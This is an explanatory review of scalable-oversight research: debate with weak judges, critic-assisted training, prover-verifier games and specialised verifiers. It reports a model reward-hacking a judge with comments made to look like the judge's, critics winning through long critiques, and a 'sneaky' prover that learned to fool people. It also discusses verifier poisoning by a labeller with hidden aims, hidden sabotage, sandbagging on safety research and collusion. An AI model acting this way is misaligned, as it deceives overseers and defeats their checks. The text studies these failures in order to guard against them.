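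Early results with model judges were mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks. Judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Compared with judges that answered the questions on their own, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, it helped a little or not at all.

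Debate was more useful against a strong model's own mistakes. When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, the judge believed it equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers and only slightly more of the right ones. The team also suspected that judges had too little practice at judging arguments, because ordinary training teaches models to answer questions. They suggested fine-tuning judges on debates, which would make the judges specialised verifiers.

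*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at when a critic helps. A strong model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles and argued for each answer. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then labelled the answer right or wrong. In the debate version, the strong model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. The team measured the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers. They also reviewed the transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the answer for itself.

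| Strong model and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b, code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

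In the three successful pairs, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points and its false rejection rate hardly changed. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often only summarised what the critic had said. These differences are a plausible explanation for the results but not a settled one, because there were only five pairs and the successes were among the most capable models. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

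A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. On code, a second independent adviser without a critic did not do as well as debate, so the gain there did not come from extra computation alone.

These results suggest that the benefits of a specialised verifier and of debate may not simply add together. A verifier that already judges better than the critic gains little from the critic's objections, and a scalar reward model can't check an objection unless its training included debate exchanges. A specialised model might be more useful as the critic, whose usefulness depends on being better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested neither arrangement, because they used only prompted general models.

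### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model, a harder test than labelling fixed answers. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. The judge saw no answer key. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in the solution's favour. In the debate version, the same model also wrote critiques, and its reward for these was the remaining share of votes.

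Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. More importantly, accuracy without a critic then fell as the model learned tricks such as adding comments made to look like the judge's. About 90% of its outputs did this by 30% of the way through the run. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps, and the judge's verdicts remained much more reliable.

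The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The team thinks players trained through debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers constrain them.

Two smaller experiments bear on specialised verifiers. In the first, critics that had not trained alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to train a specialised critic once and reuse it. In the second, the team trained the critic on true labels. It learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the right verdict. The weak judge seems to have been the bottleneck, so a trained classifier might be more useful as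 the judge than as an adviser to one. But this classifier was as large as the model it checked, so the result doesn't show that a small one could do the same.

Debate also seems to help people more reliably than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

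The weakest judges may need a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models work through their disagreement step by step and show the judge the outcome. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 points on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by about 3 points. A weak judge probably finds an agreed line of reasoning easier to follow. However, two models with the same blind spot could agree on the same mistake.

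Human judges also make errors that debaters can exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective puzzles. In most of the debates, one side's arguments had been rewritten to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only debates that had already swayed at least one model judge, so a typical rewrite would probably have a smaller effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for arguments that sway judges.

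### Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, the overseer is a specialised verifier from the start, and the strong model learns to write solutions that the verifier can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics and models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. They wanted a pair of models with two properties:

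completeness = the strong model's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them

soundness = the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a similar model that is trying to fool it

Training alternates between the two models. In each round, the small verifier learns from solutions written in earlier rounds, using the answer key to tell which are correct. The large model, called the prover, then trains against that verifier in two roles. Its reward is highest for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly in the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly in the sneaky role. A correct solution written in the sneaky role gets a lower reward than any wrong one, however highly the verifier scores it. The sneaky solutions then become training data for the next verifier.

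Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, even by attacks they had not been trained on. The helpful solutions also became easier for people to check in limited time. But people got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the method also trains a model to deceive people. Developers would have to keep that version away from users.

Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check also makes it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, note that Kirchner and colleagues' prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. They instead use one model to solve the problem and a separate translator to rewrite the solution in a form that a 1.5B verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions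 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. That version did not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score. Kim and Lee also used old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

These games are the best evidence that a small specialised verifier can be central to scalable oversight, because the verifier is repeatedly trained on solutions designed to fool it. But every round needs an answer key, and the verifier can be expected to resist only attackers similar to the prover used in training. A much stronger model could still find convincing wrong solutions unlike any the verifier has seen.

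### The case for training overseers

Transluce, a research organisation, is betting that specialised training can keep oversight level with AI progress. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes a plan to train oversight agents on vast amounts of safety-relevant data. AI has improved fastest where training data is plentiful, and AI systems produce plenty of data about themselves, including records of agents' actions and models' internal activations.

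Many oversight tasks are also hard to do but easy to check. For example, finding a situation in which a chatbot encourages a distressed user to harm themselves may take a long search, but anyone can recognise the result. Transluce uses this difference to train investigator agents. A person describes a behaviour, and a tool called Docent turns the description into detailed criteria. Reinforcement learning then rewards the investigator for writing inputs that make the tested model meet those criteria. When a behaviour is very rare, the investigator gets almost no rewards to learn from, so Transluce developed a way to give partial credit for getting closer.

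Some evidence suggests that this kind of training works. An 8B model that Transluce trained to describe what activates individual neurons did better than the much larger GPT-4. The team scored the descriptions by how well they predicted the neurons' real activity, not by a judge's opinion. If oversight skill can improve separately from general ability, overseers can get better without better general models, and groups outside the largest AI companies can build them. But Transluce's agents explain models and search for failures, which doesn't show that a small verifier can reliably accept or reject a strong model's outputs.

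Some of the most important failures are also hard to check once found. Expert programmers may miss well-hidden sabotage in code, and it is hard to prove that a model did poor safety research on purpose. Supporters reply that developers can break such judgments into simpler claims and check each one. That should help in some cases, but someone still has to notice when the list of claims is incomplete.

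Small overseers may also be easier to trust. To conceal hidden aims, a model would have to understand its situation, plan ahead and behave well while people are watching. A small model trained to give one kind of verdict is probably less able than a frontier model to do this or to collude with the model it supervises. A frontier judge offers even less reassurance if it comes from the same family as the supervised model.

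A small verifier inherits tendencies from its parent model and from the model that labelled its data, so its size doesn't guarantee good judgment. This objection is mostly about accuracy, which developers can measure more easily than hidden aims. The argument from size is still one of the better reasons to include small verifiers in a scheme, though it rests on reasoning about what small models can do rather than on measurements.

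### The case against, and the replies

The most serious objection is that the verifier's training labels may come from the supervised model or a closely related one. The verifier could then share the supervised model's errors. A labeller with hidden aims could also deliberately mislabel a few examples to teach the verifier to ignore a particular kind of sabotage.

Supporters can point to labels that don't depend on trusting the supervised model, such as those from formal proof checkers, unit tests and answer keys. Developers can also plant known flaws in good outputs, and people can check a core set of examples, as Skywork's annotators did. This reply is good for mathematics and code but weaker for research plans or advice, where such labels are scarce and an overseer is most needed. A verifier trained on labelled mathematics might transfer to those subjects, but the evidence on unfamiliar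 material gives little reason to count on it.

Another problem is that developers train a verifier to detect the failures they have thought of, and a strong system may fail in other ways. They can use many verifiers and send unfamiliar cases to a general judge, but the verifiers' confident mistakes would still get through. A general judge also misses some kinds of failure, but these gaps are quicker to fix.

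A verifier also stays the same while the supervised model improves, unless developers retrain it. In the Elo illustration, if each new version of the supervised model gained 100 points, two versions would cancel out a 200-point benefit from specialised training. Singh and colleagues found that judges recovered accuracy when retrained on newer models' answers, and prover-verifier games include retraining in the method. Developers can also use the same data to rebuild a verifier on a better parent model. But retraining on new outputs requires new labels, and as the supervised model gets stronger, its mistakes become harder for people to label correctly.

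Developers could use a verifier only to audit finished models, which would give the supervised model far fewer chances to learn the verifier's weaknesses. But the verifier could then no longer reward good behaviour during training, which is much of what scalable oversight is for.

On balance, the arguments support using a specialised verifier as one layer of a scheme, to detect failures that developers can describe and label independently, but not as the only source of reward for a much stronger model.

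### Knowledge the overseer will not keep

Encouraging results about weak overseers can depend on an advantage that disappears as models improve. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it. People seemed able to get good answers from a system they couldn't fully trust.

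Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Many may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. If people know a share K of the answers and the model is right on a share M of all questions, known and unknown alike, this strategy gives

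team accuracy = K + (1 − K) × M

With K at 30% and M at 70%, the team scores 79%, nine points above the model alone. If M rises to 95%, the team scores 96.5%, only 1.5 points above the model. The people never had to spot a flaw in the model's reasoning, so the early success is weak evidence of whether they could supervise a stronger model.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, which participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly. In one study, 192 people answered four questions each. Talking to the model raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, still lower than if they had always accepted its answers. Showing them arguments for both options did not raise accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong, which fits the results on debate.

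In the other study, 106 people answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Those who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check got 73% right, compared with 74% for the rest. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This is a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A group of ten people with no AI help also got 73% right.

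The same problem may affect Engels and colleagues' finding that stronger judges do better in debates. The questions did not get harder as the judges improved, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

A specialised verifier can have a temporary advantage of this kind too. It may beat a general judge because its training data covered facts that current supervised models often get wrong. Once the next model has learned those facts, its remaining errors will be about other things, and the verifier's training may not help find them.
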